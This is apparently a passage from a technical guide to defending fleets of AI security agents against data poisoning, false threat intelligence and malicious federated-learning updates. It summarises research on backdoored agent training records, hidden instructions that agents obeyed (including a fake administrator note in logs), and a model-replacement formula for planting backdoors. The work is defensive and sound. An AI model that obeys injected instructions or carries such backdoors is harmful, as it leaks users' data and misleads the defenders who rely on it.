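Some theory suggests that comparing rounds of data with each other can help. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses one such defence, task-to-task verification, where a task corresponds to one round of new data. With this defence, the model still converges if the number of poisoned rounds grows more slowly than the total number of rounds. A captured gateway that uploads poison every week violates that condition.

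### Records of what agents did

A reinforcement-learning defender learns from records of earlier actions and their results, so if a gateway falsely reports that an action worked, the defender may learn to repeat it. In 2018, Yi Han and colleagues poisoned the training of such a defender in a simulated network. They found that reversing some of its rewards, or falsifying its information about which machines were compromised, could lead it to defend the network badly.

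Language-model agents can learn from records too. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested agents that handle retail requests with software tools and agents that use websites. Neither was a security agent. The researchers trained new agents on a mix of clean and poisoned records. In each poisoned record, an agent encountered a harmless-looking trigger and then sent private information to the attacker's server.

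| Agent | Clean records | Poisoned records | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4,000 | 40 | 0% |
| Tool use | 4,000 | 80 | 1% |
| Tool use | 4,000 | 100 | 97% |
| Web use | 45,000 | 225 | Just above 0%, the fewest with any effect |
| Web use | 45,000 | 454 | 99% |

An attacker can also poison the records without having access to them. In another test, Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and tool results that a stronger "teacher" agent read while it was producing training records. The teacher sometimes obeyed, and a smaller agent trained on its records learned to do the same. After this training, the smaller agent obeyed the hidden instructions in 100% of the tool tasks, up from 17%, and in 92% of the web tasks, up from 41%. It also completed 44% of the tool tasks, up from 23%, so an owner who looked only at performance would see an improvement.

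A security agent is exposed to the same attack because it reads file names, emails and log entries that attackers write. If the agent obeys an instruction in one of these, it uploads poisoned data to the central service even though the agent itself is not malicious.

The researchers also ran four guard models, which screen text for dangerous content, on the records from the teacher, but these did not solve the problem. The best one on web records found 69% of the 1,242 poisoned records and flagged no clean ones, but the poisoned records it missed still outnumbered the 225 that had produced an effect in the earlier test. On tool records, the model that found the most poisoned records caught only 21% of them and wrongly flagged half of the clean data. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defences deal with malicious instructions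 given to a running agent, with less work on poisoning.

### How many poisoned records are enough

The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs may not grow with the amount of clean data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger and ended in gibberish, to make the models produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

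The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues also trained existing models further and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

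Suppose that 10,000 agents each upload 100 records a week, for a total of one million. If 250 poisoned records were enough to poison the model, an attacker could supply them from three agents, and they would make up only 0.025% of that week's data. The attacker would still need only three agents if the fleet were ten times as large.

The figure of 250 may be too low or too high for a security fleet. Souly and colleagues trained the model to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. Each of their poisoned documents also contained between 400 and 900 tokens (short pieces of text) of gibberish, which gave the model hundreds of chances to learn from one document, while a flow record is a single row of about 80 numbers with one label. But a detector may go through its training data dozens of times, so it could learn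 from fewer records.

The choice of trigger also matters. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the web records, a natural-sounding trigger worked 98% of the time, while a random string of similar length worked only 8% of the time. Spelter and colleagues measured shares of poisoned records on a single dataset, so we can't tell from their results whether the number or the share matters for intrusion detectors. An owner can find out for a particular model by planting test backdoors in a copy of its training data.

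*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that relies on a model gradually recovering from a backdoor as it trains on clean data. However, the backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues planted still worked more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean examples.

### Six checks before training

No single check stops all these attacks, so the central service can apply the following six in order, starting with the one that uses the fewest resources. The examples use the fleet of 10,000 agents and an attacker who controls three of them.

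#### Authenticate the source

Each agent signs its uploads with a key that only it holds, and the central service accepts only records with a valid signature. This stops an attacker from inventing a thousand agents and uploading records in their names. Signing does not keep out bad records from captured agents, or from an honest agent that has recorded traffic composed by an attacker.

Some honest agents will fail the check because their keys have expired or their clocks are wrong. A device that has just been attacked may well be among them. The service should therefore set failed uploads aside for a person to examine, rather than delete them.

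#### Cap each source's influence

Without a cap, the three agents could send 10,000 records each and supply 2.9% of the week's data. A cap of 100 records per agent brings their share back to 0.03%. Bursztein recommends either such a cap or giving less weight to each additional example from the same user.

Lowering the cap for every agent reduces the number of poisoned records but does not further reduce the attacker's share. If the service accepts only ten records from each agent, the attacker needs 25 agents to supply 250. Each customer should also have a cap, because an attacker who breaks into one company may capture all of its agents. A patient attacker can still stay below every cap by spreading the poisoned records over many weeks.

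A cap of ten removes 900,000 of the million records from training. If one clinic sends 80 records of an attack that nobody else has seen, the cap removes 70 of the only 80 examples. Capping only records that closely resemble one another would keep more of the ordinary data, but it would not help the clinic, whose 80 records probably look alike. The service should send the removed records to analysts, who can still examine them.

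#### Obtain labels independently

The service should treat an agent's verdict as unverified and label the record itself, using a sandbox, several detectors or an expert. For a network flow, it also needs evidence such as the captured packets, because the numerical record alone may not contain enough information to check the label. Relabelling would stop false reports like those spammers sent to Gmail, but not correctly labelled samples that hide a backdoor.

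Experts can examine only a small part of a million records. If 250 are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has a 22% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 10,000 has a 92% chance. The expert must also recognise the poisoned record. Language models are cheaper but unreliable. When Boisvert and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to identify malicious actions, it found all of them in the web test but none in the tool test, where it also flagged 89% of the harmless actions.

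If the service drops every record on which its labellers disagree, it will lose many new attacks, because those are what existing tools are most likely to disagree about. Sending the disputed records to the experts first makes more sense.

#### Hold data back before use

Waiting gives the service time to discover that an agent was compromised, and other security companies time to identify a new file. A one-week delay would keep out the three agents' records if somebody discovered the break-in within that week. It would not stop an attacker who stayed hidden longer, and it would do little against slow changes to what counts as normal.

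The delay discards no records, but it makes each one a week older when training begins. With weekly releases and one day of testing, the average wait for a defence would rise from 4.5 days to 11.5. The service can shorten the wait for an urgent new attack by having an expert confirm a few records and release them for training early.

#### Compare with a trusted reference set

A trusted reference set is a small collection of clean data that the service controls and no agent can change. Bursztein recommends filling it with known attacks and normal content, and refusing to release a model that fails on it. The service can also train one model with a suspicious group of uploads and another without it, then compare their errors on this set. Both methods catch poison that damages ordinary performance. They can easily miss a backdoor, because the reference set is unlikely to contain its trigger.

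Spelter and colleagues used trusted data in a way that can find one. They trained a second model on a small set of clean flows, then altered one feature at a time in both models' inputs. For each feature, they measured the smallest change that made most attacks look harmless, and how often the best change worked. They took the difference between the two models on each measure and divided it by the largest difference for any feature. With d and a as the two results, they ranked the features by

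Score = (d + a + √(d² + a²)) / 3.

When the trigger was in the duration of the flow, that feature scored 1.07 and the next one 0.67. The result was less clear when the trigger was in the total time between returning packets, which scored 0.89 while a clean feature scored 0.91. The second model still helped a lot, since the poisoned feature ranked only 21st in another test without it. Once the service has identified a suspect feature, it can search the uploads for records with unusual values and remove them. The search examines one feature at a time, so a trigger spread over several features may be harder to find.

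This step is particularly likely to reject records of new attacks and records from unusual sites, because both are expected to differ from older data. An automatic rule that rejects the most unusual 1% would remove 10,000 records a week, possibly including every example of a new attack. Analysts should examine the unusual records in groups and add the ones they can verify to the reference set. Otherwise the set will slowly go out of date, and screening will reject more legitimate data every month.

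#### Keep lineage records

A lineage record is the history of one piece of training data: which agent sent it and when, what software the agent was running, who or what assigned the label, which checks the data passed, and which models trained on it. The service should store these records where an attacker who can change the training data cannot also change them.

Lineage records limit the damage from poison discovered later, though they do not block it. Suppose the company learns that an attacker has controlled the three agents for eight weeks. It can use lineage records to find the agents' 2,400 records and the models trained on them, then retrain those models without that data. Without lineage records, it would have to distrust all eight million records from that period.

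The histories are no use if nobody discovers the poison, and they can mislead when an honest agent has recorded an attacker's traffic. The company will rarely know exactly when an agent was captured, so when it uses the histories to exclude poisoned data, it will probably also exclude some honest records from before the capture. Those may include the agent's record of the break-in, which analysts should keep even if no model trains on it.

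## Screening shared threat intelligence

Shared threat intelligence reaches the agents without going through training or the tests that follow it, so the central service has to catch false items before sending them to the 10,000 gateways.

### How intelligence reaches an agent

Most shared intelligence consists of indicators. The usual format is STIX (Structured Threat Information eXpression), which has labelled fields for details such as an item's type, date and producer. A companion protocol, TAXII, moves STIX items between computers over an encrypted web connection. An analyst writes an item, a provider stores it on a TAXII server, and the central service fetches it and can turn an address in it into a firewall rule.

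Organisations also exchange indicators through MISP, an open-source platform where members of a sharing group post what they have found. VirusTotal scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus products and shares the results with security companies.

*Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analyzes about 6 million STIX items that ten public sources released between 2014 and 2023. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90% of them. Only 0.09% of the indicators included a detection rule that a machine could apply directly, and more than half gave their information as prose. Of the items about attackers, 19% contained incorrect information.

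Language-model agents can also use the prose in the reports. In a method called retrieval-augmented generation, the agent searches a collection of reports, adds the most relevant passages to its input and reasons from them.

An owner must decide which items trigger an action and which only inform a judgement. A gateway can automatically quarantine a file whose hash matches a list, while a report that links an address to a criminal group might only make the agent more suspicious of that address. Language-model agents blur this distinction, because the same agent may read the report and then issue a firewall command.

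### Getting defenders to block a legitimate service

An attacker can report something harmless as malicious so that defenders block it. In August 2015, anonymous former employees of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky told Reuters that the company had done this to rivals including Microsoft and AVG (article reprinted by Lincoln Daily News). They said staff studied how rival products detected malware, then doctored legitimate files. If a doctored file looked enough like the original, a rival's product would flag the original too. Microsoft was a useful target because many smaller companies followed its verdicts.

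Kaspersky called the accusations "meritless and simply false", and they remain unproven. But both sides agree that the method works. Kaspersky told Reuters that it had been a victim of the same trick in November 2012, when an unknown party led it to flag files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform.

There is better evidence that security companies copied one another. Kaspersky acknowledges that it uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal in 2010 as an experiment. Krebs on Security (2015) describes a test in which a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky had detected them as malicious. According to Reuters, as many as 14 other companies then flagged the files. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, said that both his company and Kaspersky had looked for ways to expose firms that accepted rivals' verdicts blindly.

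### Vouching for something malicious

Attackers can also do the opposite and persuade defenders that a hostile file or address is safe. Convincing false reports have been easy to produce for years. In 2021 Priyanka Ranade and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on threat reports and used it to write fake ones. Security professionals accepted most of the fakes as true.

In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested how a language model responds to such a report. They assembled about 300 excerpts from security companies' reports, news articles and Wikipedia, then added an invented blog post about a domain that an attacker planned to use later. The post described the domain as a harmless update server, cited a clean VirusTotal result and advised readers to suppress alerts. When asked about the domain, the model concluded it was benign. No honest source contradicted the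 post, because nobody else had written about the domain yet.

Their defence gives each document a credibility score, adapted from the method that Google used to rank web pages:

1. A language model compares documents on similar subjects. If a later document continues the discussion in an earlier one, it counts as a citation of the earlier one.
2. A document earns a higher score when documents that themselves have high scores cite it.
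3. The score falls slowly once a document is old, and rises if its authors' earlier work scored well.
4. The system retrieves twice as many passages as it needs, then keeps the half with the highest scores.

With this scoring, the model answered that it did not know whether the domain was safe. The researchers also tested it on five questions about known hacking groups, using ten false passages per question to try to outweigh the established facts. The model answered four correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which it had retrieved only false passages. Five questions are too few to establish how reliable the method is. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an honest first report from an unknown author gets a low score, and they did not measure how often this would suppress a real warning.

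Whether an agent rejects false intelligence depends heavily on whether it has other evidence. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, gave agents false write-ups about software flaws that the agents were trying to exploit. Each write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to produce. In tests on 11 real flaws, the agent rejected the false claims about three famous ones, which its model had learned about in detail during training. It accepted seven of the eight claims about flaws disclosed after that training. The exception was a claim about the database Redis, which the agent could refute because its model had learned enough about Redis.

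Park and colleagues divide claims by what the agent can use to check them. When the agent can check a claim against source code, it almost always rejects false ones. When the check depends on general knowledge, newer models do better than older ones. When it depends on how another program behaves when it runs, every model they tested accepted false claims, and none of the agents tried to run the program to check.

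One remedy was instructing the agents to separate claims they could verify from those they could not. In five challenges this cut acceptance of the false claims from 100% to about zero, but the agents had source code they could use instead. Retrieving several documents helped only when one of them was correct. These agents were attackers in a test, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. A defensive agent with the same weakness could delay an urgent patch because a false write-up said the flaw was impossible to exploit.

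Honest sources can also mislead a model when they contradict each other. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that contradictory sources were the largest of three categories of failure for general-purpose models. An attacker may therefore be able to confuse an agent with a few conflicting reports, without convincing it of any particular claim.

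### Instructions hidden in shared text

Hidden instructions can misdirect an agent while it works and also corrupt the records it uploads for training. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of language models that read security logs, describes a web request that includes a fake administrator's note asking for the event to be marked benign. The server logs the request as usual, and the model then reads the attacker's instruction in the log.

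Shared intelligence has the same weakness even in a structured format. A STIX item can have a valid address in one field and a command to the agent in its description, even when the collection of reports containing it has a valid signature.

*Double Agents* (AI Now Institute, July 2026) presents an attack on agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers hid instructions in software that they asked the agents to check for security problems, and the agents ran the attacker's code on the user's computer. The institute concludes that nobody can fix this within the model, because current models cannot reliably distinguish data from instructions. It advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. It considers human approval an inadequate safeguard, since people under time pressure tend to approve whatever the agent proposes.

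Following this advice strictly would rule out most of the agents in this field, since their job is to read untrusted data. A less drastic option is to separate reading from acting. One model with no tools reads the report and fills in a short form with the address, the date and the type of threat. An ordinary program rejects any entry that is not a valid address, date or type, and only the completed form reaches the agent that can act. This keeps hidden commands out, but the form can still contain a false address, so the service still has to decide whether to believe it.

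### What a second source adds

Suppose that 1% of the addresses the gateways encounter are bad, and that a feed lists 60% of the bad ones and 0.5% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 addresses, 1,000 are bad and 99,000 are good. The feed lists 600 of the bad ones and 495 of the good ones, so the chance that a listed address is bad is

600 / (600 + 495) ≈ 55%.

If a gateway blocked every address on this feed, almost half of its blocks would be mistakes, even though the feed wrongly lists only one good address in 200.

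A second feed that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently would list 360 of the first feed's 600 bad addresses, but only two or three of its 495 good ones. An address on both feeds would therefore be bad about 99% of the time. If the second feed copies the first, all 1,095 addresses appear on both, and the chance that one is bad stays at 55%.

Partial copying does more damage than one might expect. In the table, the second feed copies a share of the first feed's entries unchecked and evaluates the rest independently.

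| Share of entries copied | Bad addresses on both feeds | Good addresses on both feeds | Chance that an address on both is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 360 | 2 | 99% |
| 1% | 362 | 7 | 98% |
| 10% | 384 | 52 | 88% |
| 50% | 480 | 249 | 66% |
| 100% | 600 | 495 | 55% |

When the second feed copies one entry in ten, about 12% of the addresses that appear on both feeds are harmless, compared with less than 1% when it copies nothing.

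Real feeds overlap very little. In 2020 *A different cup of TI* compared two commercial threat intelligence providers and found that their indicators for the same attackers overlapped by 2.5% to 4.0%. Jin and colleagues found that 4.1% of STIX items were duplicates across providers, while 37.9% were duplicates within a single provider's data. Counting items without removing duplicates would therefore often count one provider's opinion twice.

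Low overlap suggests that wholesale copying is rare among these sources, but it also makes it hard to confirm one source's entries with another. If two feeds were independent, we could estimate one feed's coverage from the share of the other's correct entries that it also lists. By that measure, the paid feeds' coverage of bad addresses is closer to 4% than to the 60% in the example. The estimate is rough because the companies may observe different victims. Even so, a rule that accepted only indicators found on both feeds would discard at least 96% of what either company sold.

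High overlap between two lists does not prove that one copied the other, because both may have recorded the same busy attackers. In measurements from 2017 and 2018, 93% of the addresses on a small list of password-guessing machines also appeared on a much larger list, which could have happened either way.

Two separately run feeds can also make the same mistake. An attacker can send scanning packets with a hospital's address forged as the sender. If both feeds list every address that scans their honeypots, both will list the hospital, even though neither copied the other. The service should therefore check how each feed learned of an address, as well as how many feeds list it.

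### Deciding what to accept

The central service can first check each report against a short list of things that agents must never block automatically, however strong the evidence. The list covers things such as the service's own update servers, DNS servers, and services that customers depend on. Without this list, an attacker could report the central service's own address as hostile, and the gateways would block the only channel through which a correction could reach them.

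A never-block list also gives attackers somewhere to hide, because they often place malware on large cloud services that thousands of legitimate sites share. The service can block the one malicious page or file and leave the rest of the shared address open. A person should review any report about an item on the list, because the report may be true.

The next consideration is the source's record. If the service has checked n of a source's past entries and confirmed k of them, a simple estimate of the source's reliability is

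(k + 1) / (n + 2).

A source with 58 confirmed entries out of 60 scores 95%, while a newcomer with two out of two scores only 75%. An attacker can easily build a good record by republishing true entries from public lists, so the service should count only entries that the source reported first. Even then, Park and colleagues warn that an attacker could publish honest material for some time before submitting a false report. A good record alone should therefore never justify a drastic action.

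To confirm a report, the service should use evidence besides other feeds. It can open a reported file in a sandbox, check a domain's registration date, or search the fleet's own logs. The logs are especially useful for catching false reports. If 3,000 gateways have contacted an address every day for a year without any sign of harm, the address probably belongs to a legitimate service, and blocking it would disrupt 3,000 sites. But a legitimate service can be hacked, so a long harmless history justifies investigating before blocking the address, but not discarding the report.

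How much confirmation is enough depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If p is the chance that an address is bad, F the cost of blocking a good address and M the cost of letting a bad one through, blocking makes sense when

p > F / (F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and the single feed in the example just passes it. If wrongly isolating a factory controller is 20 times as harmful as missing an attack on it, the threshold is 95%, which two independent feeds would pass but two feeds with 10% copying would not.

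The following table is a possible starting point for the gateways. Owners would have to adjust it to their own costs.

| Action | Evidence to require | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a connection as more suspicious | One source with a good record | 30 days |
| Block an address on every gateway | Two independent origins, or one plus the fleet's own evidence | 1 day, renewable |
| Quarantine a file | A sandbox result or expert verdict on the file itself | None, but open to appeal |
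| Isolate a machine | Evidence from that machine, not just a shared report | When a person has reviewed it |
| Suppress an alert | The service's own examination, never a shared report alone | 7 days |

Expiry dates matter most for addresses, which can be reassigned. An address that controlled malware last month may belong to a legitimate business today, whereas a file with the same hash is still the same file. A short expiry also limits the damage from a false entry that passes every check, if the feed cannot renew the entry automatically. Separate limits on what agents may do can reduce the damage further.

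Suppressing an alert needs strict rules because mistakes are harder to notice. Customers complain within the hour if the fleet blocks a legitimate service, but not if it stops raising alerts about a malicious domain. If the blog post invented by Jia and colleagues could only result in a recommendation that a person examine the domain, the attacker would gain little from it.

### What waiting costs

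Waiting for a second source to confirm a threat gives a real attacker more time. In *A different cup of TI*, the few indicators that two companies both reported appeared in one company's feed a month after the other's, on average. Public sources are faster for web addresses. Jin and colleagues found that providers shared about 72% of web addresses on or before the day they appeared on VirusTotal, but were much slower to share malware signatures. They cite a finding that 54% of malware samples are active for only 24 hours, so a defence that waits two days for confirmation would be too late for most samples.

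The earliest warnings may come from the least trusted sources. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects indicators from social media. Of 1,126 indicators that also appeared in six public feeds, the system had found 18.7% first. A service that waited for a public feed to confirm each social media report would have received those indicators later, but acting on every post would let anyone with an account add entries to its blocklist.

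Strict checks can also change what a community shares. In 2020, volunteers formed a group to block domains that exploited the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Helping hands*, the practice that kept the group's false alarms low also shifted its list towards ordinary phishing, which other defences already covered. Only 1.4% to 3.6% of the listed domains were related to COVID-19. These were the most useful because existing systems already covered only 25.1% of them when the group listed them, compared with 58.4% of the whole list.

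The gateways can avoid some of this trade-off by responding in two steps. When a plausible but unconfirmed report arrives, they can hold a new file for ten minutes or log a connection in more detail while the service investigates. If no confirmation arrives, the measure ends automatically. An attacker can still cause delays with false reports, so the service should limit how many of these measures one source can trigger in a day.

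### Legal protection for sharing in the United States

Companies are more willing to report attacks if they do not expect to be sued for it. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share threat data under its rules. Congress has let the law lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and a stopgap keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026.

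Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Renewal is stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term extension include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Sharing would still be legal if the protections lapsed again, but cautious company lawyers might hold reports back. The central service would then have fewer independent sources to check a report against.

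## Combining model updates computed on the agents

In federated learning, the central service has to combine the agents' model changes into one model without knowing which changes come from captured agents.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard method, federated averaging. One round has five steps:

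1. The central service picks a random group of agents and sends them the current model.
2. Each agent trains the model on its own records, usually going through them several times.
3. Each agent sends back its new model, or just the change from the old one, and reports how many records it used.
4. The service averages the models, giving more weight to agents with more records.
5. The average becomes the current model for the next round.

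The formula for step 4 is

w(t+1) = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k(t+1),

where w_k(t+1) is the new model from agent k, n_k is the number of records it used, and n is the total for all the agents in the round. Because the agents do more training between uploads, this method needs 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than sending a change after every training step. McMahan and colleagues left the problem of corrupted changes for others to solve.

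An attacker can exploit the weights because the service cannot count records that stay on the gateways. If nine gateways report 1,000 records each and a captured one falsely reports 91,000, the captured gateway gets 91% of the weight. The service can avoid this by giving every agent the same weight, as in the examples below.

### Why one agent can control an average

A model change contains millions of numbers, but one is enough to show the problem. Suppose nine honest gateways send 1 and a captured gateway sends −89. The mean is

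(9 × 1 − 89) / 10 = −8,

so the model moves in the opposite direction from the one that nine of the ten gateways asked for. The median, which is the middle value, is still 1.

The attacker can make the mean equal any value T by having the captured gateway send 10T − 9. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that this attack works against every weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights, however many honest agents take part. The attacker needs to know or guess what the other agents will send.

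Model replacement applies the same arithmetic to a whole model. Let G be the current model, X the attacker's backdoored version of it, and m the number of agents in the round. The captured agent sends the change

m × (X − G).

Averaging divides this by m, which leaves X − G, and adding that to G gives X. The average also includes the honest changes, but they nearly cancel out once the model has learned most of what it can. In the more general version in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), the multiplier also depends on how far the service moves the model in each round.

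Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier with 100 participants and a word predictor with about 83,000. One malicious participant in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs. The backdoor then faded gradually, but in the word predictor even a poorly chosen one lasted more than 20 rounds. In repeated attacks on the image classifier, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants did as well as one who controlled 20% but could only poison their data.

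*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic than slow poisoning because it requires more control and has to happen when the model has nearly finished learning. But a security detector keeps training as attacks change, so a captured agent will get many chances to try it. A better reason to worry less about model replacement is that a change 100 times as long as usual is easy to notice, at least when the service can see individual changes.

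### Five rules that limit outliers

The aggregation rules below replace or modify the plain average. In each, x_i is the change from agent i, n is the number of agents in the round, f is the number of attackers among them, and ‖x‖ is the length of a change x (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers).

- *Coordinate-wise median* handles each number in the change separately and takes the middle value across the agents. Attackers must make up less than half of the round.
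- *Trimmed mean* also handles each number separately. It drops the largest share β and the smallest share β of the values, then averages the rest. β must be at least as large as the attackers' share, and less than half.
- *Krum* selects one agent's entire change, the one that lies closest to its neighbours. Each agent's score is s(i) = Σ ‖x_i − x_j‖², summed over the n − f − 2 agents closest to it, and the lowest score wins. The proof requires n > 2f + 2. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring changes.
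- *Norm clipping* shortens any change longer than a limit M, by replacing x_i with x_i / max(1, ‖x_i‖/M), and then averages. It sets no maximum number of attackers, but f of them can together contribute up to fM/n to the average.
- *FLTrust* has the service compute its own change, x_0, on a trusted reference set. Each agent gets a trust score of max(0, cos(x_i, x_0)), which is 1 if its change points the same way as x_0 and 0 if it points sideways or backwards. The service rescales every change to the length of x_0 and averages them, weighted by trust score. Honest agents need not be a majority, but the reference set must be clean and representative.

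*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) formally defines the median and the trimmed mean. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) tested clipping against an attacker who knows M, the maximum permitted length of a change. This assumption is sensible because such an attacker can send a malicious change of exactly that length.

The table applies the rules to the ten gateways.

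| Rule | Result when nine send 1 and one sends −89 | Attackers allowed among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −8 | None |
| Median | 1 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 1 | 1, or up to 3 with a higher f |
| Norm clipping, M = 1 | 0.8 | No fixed limit, but each one adds to the damage |
| FLTrust, x_0 = 1 | 1 | No fixed limit, if the reference set is good |

To use Krum or the trimmed mean, the owner has to estimate in advance how many malicious gateways will be in each round, not in the whole fleet. Suppose an attacker controls 100 of 10,000 gateways and the service picks 100 at random for each round. Each round will include one malicious gateway on average, and only about one round in 2,000 will include more than five. But the service can only pick gateways that are online. If the attacker keeps all its gateways online while four in five honest ones are offline, the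 average rises to almost five, and an estimate of five will often be too low.

Adding honest agents does not remove an attacker's influence either. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) showed that the error of the trimmed mean, leaving out constants and logarithms, is about

α/√r + 1/√(rn),

where α is the attackers' share and r is the number of records on each agent. The second term shrinks as more agents join, but the first does not. With 10,000 agents and 10,000 records on each, the two terms are equal when α is 1%. If attackers hold 10%, their term is ten times the other. The result also depends on all the agents drawing their data from the same source, which is rarely true of a security fleet.

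### Honest agents that look malicious

The nine honest gateways in the example sent identical updates. Real gateways' updates differ because factories, clinics and warehouses have different traffic, and an attacker can exploit those differences. *Fall of Empires* (2019) illustrates this with three honest agents that send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers that send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which moves the model in the opposite direction from the honest mean, even though most of the agents are honest and one of them sent that value.

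Krum has the same weakness. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues holds only if the honest changes are close together compared with the length of the ideal change. By their formula, with ten agents and one attacker, the typical distance between an honest change and the ideal one must be less than about 21% of the ideal change's length. With three attackers, the limit is about 11%. If the agents have very different data, the distance could easily exceed these limits.

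*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a bound for a slightly different version of Krum that does not need the honest changes to be close together. The squared error is at most the variance of the honest changes multiplied by

κ = 6 × (1 + f/(n − 2f)).

For ten agents, κ is 6.75 with one attacker and 18 with four. With the number of attackers fixed, the error can still grow in proportion to the honest agents' disagreement. Replacing each change with the average of its nearest neighbours before applying the rule reduces that disagreement but also weakens whatever is specific to one site.

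That loss can be serious. Suppose nine gateways each send 1, while a hospital that has just met a new attack honestly sends 6. The median is 1 and Krum also selects 1, so the hospital's update has no effect under either rule. An automatic filter for unusual training records could discard the first examples of a new attack in the same way. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, warn that a robust rule may reject useful changes from unusual sites or accept malicious ones that resemble them.

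One response is to adjust the filter's strictness in each round according to how widely the changes are scattered, as *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does. When the changes are close together, the filter exaggerates small differences to expose a hidden backdoor. It exaggerates them less when the changes are scattered, to avoid penalizing honest agents with unusual data. An attacker with several agents might exploit this by having some of them send scattered changes, which would make the filter less strict with the others.

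Adaptive attackers train a malicious change to stay within the normal range. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this by penalising the malicious model during training for anything the service's detector would flag as unusual. They assumed the attacker knows how the detector works. They also found that Krum could make their attack more effective, because if it selects the malicious change, no honest changes remain to dilute it.

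The same approach works on adapters for language models. In *Graph Representation-Based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025) simulated seven agents, two of them malicious, learning to sort news articles. The malicious agents observed the honest updates and produced similar ones that harmed the shared model. Average accuracy fell from about 92% to 82%, compared with 89% under two older attacks. The malicious updates stayed about as close to the combined update as the honest ones did, which suggests that filters would miss them, but the researchers did not test this against actual filters. The attackers also had to read other agents' uploads, which ordinary encryption makes much harder.

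### How the defences performed on intrusion detection

Most tests of these rules use pictures or text. In *When Does Trust Help?* (October 2026), Tusar and Sazid tested several defences on network traffic and tried to remove the flaws that had made earlier results look better than they were.

They simulated ten clients, normally with two attackers, and trained a small neural network to classify connections from three public datasets. They ran each test six times with different random seeds. The clients' data was uneven, and a parameter called the Dirichlet α set how uneven. Smaller values mean greater differences between clients, and the main setting was 0.3. The attackers reversed the direction of their changes to damage the model, and also planted a backdoor that made attacks look harmless. The backdoor's trigger added a fixed amount to several traffic features, which had been rescaled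 so that one unit equaled one standard deviation.

The researchers compared plain averaging with FLTrust and with their own defence, RepGuard. RepGuard trains a reference model on a trusted dataset, then scores each client's model by its accuracy on that dataset and by how closely its internal features and outputs match the reference model's. With ten clients, of which up to two are attackers, it keeps the six with the highest scores, so it excludes at least two honest clients in every round. RepGuard+ is an extended version.

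The table shows the attack success rate with a strong trigger of size 5.

| Dataset | Plain averaging | FLTrust | RepGuard | RepGuard+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.33 | About 1.0 | About 1.0 | About 1.0 |
| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | 0.999 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

On the first dataset, the backdoor worked about 95% of the time whatever the defence. On the third, the defences reduced its success rate from 99.9% to between 40% and 59%. RepGuard+ did better than FLTrust there, but the difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. Plain averaging appears safest on NF-ToN-IoT only because it produced a weaker classifier.

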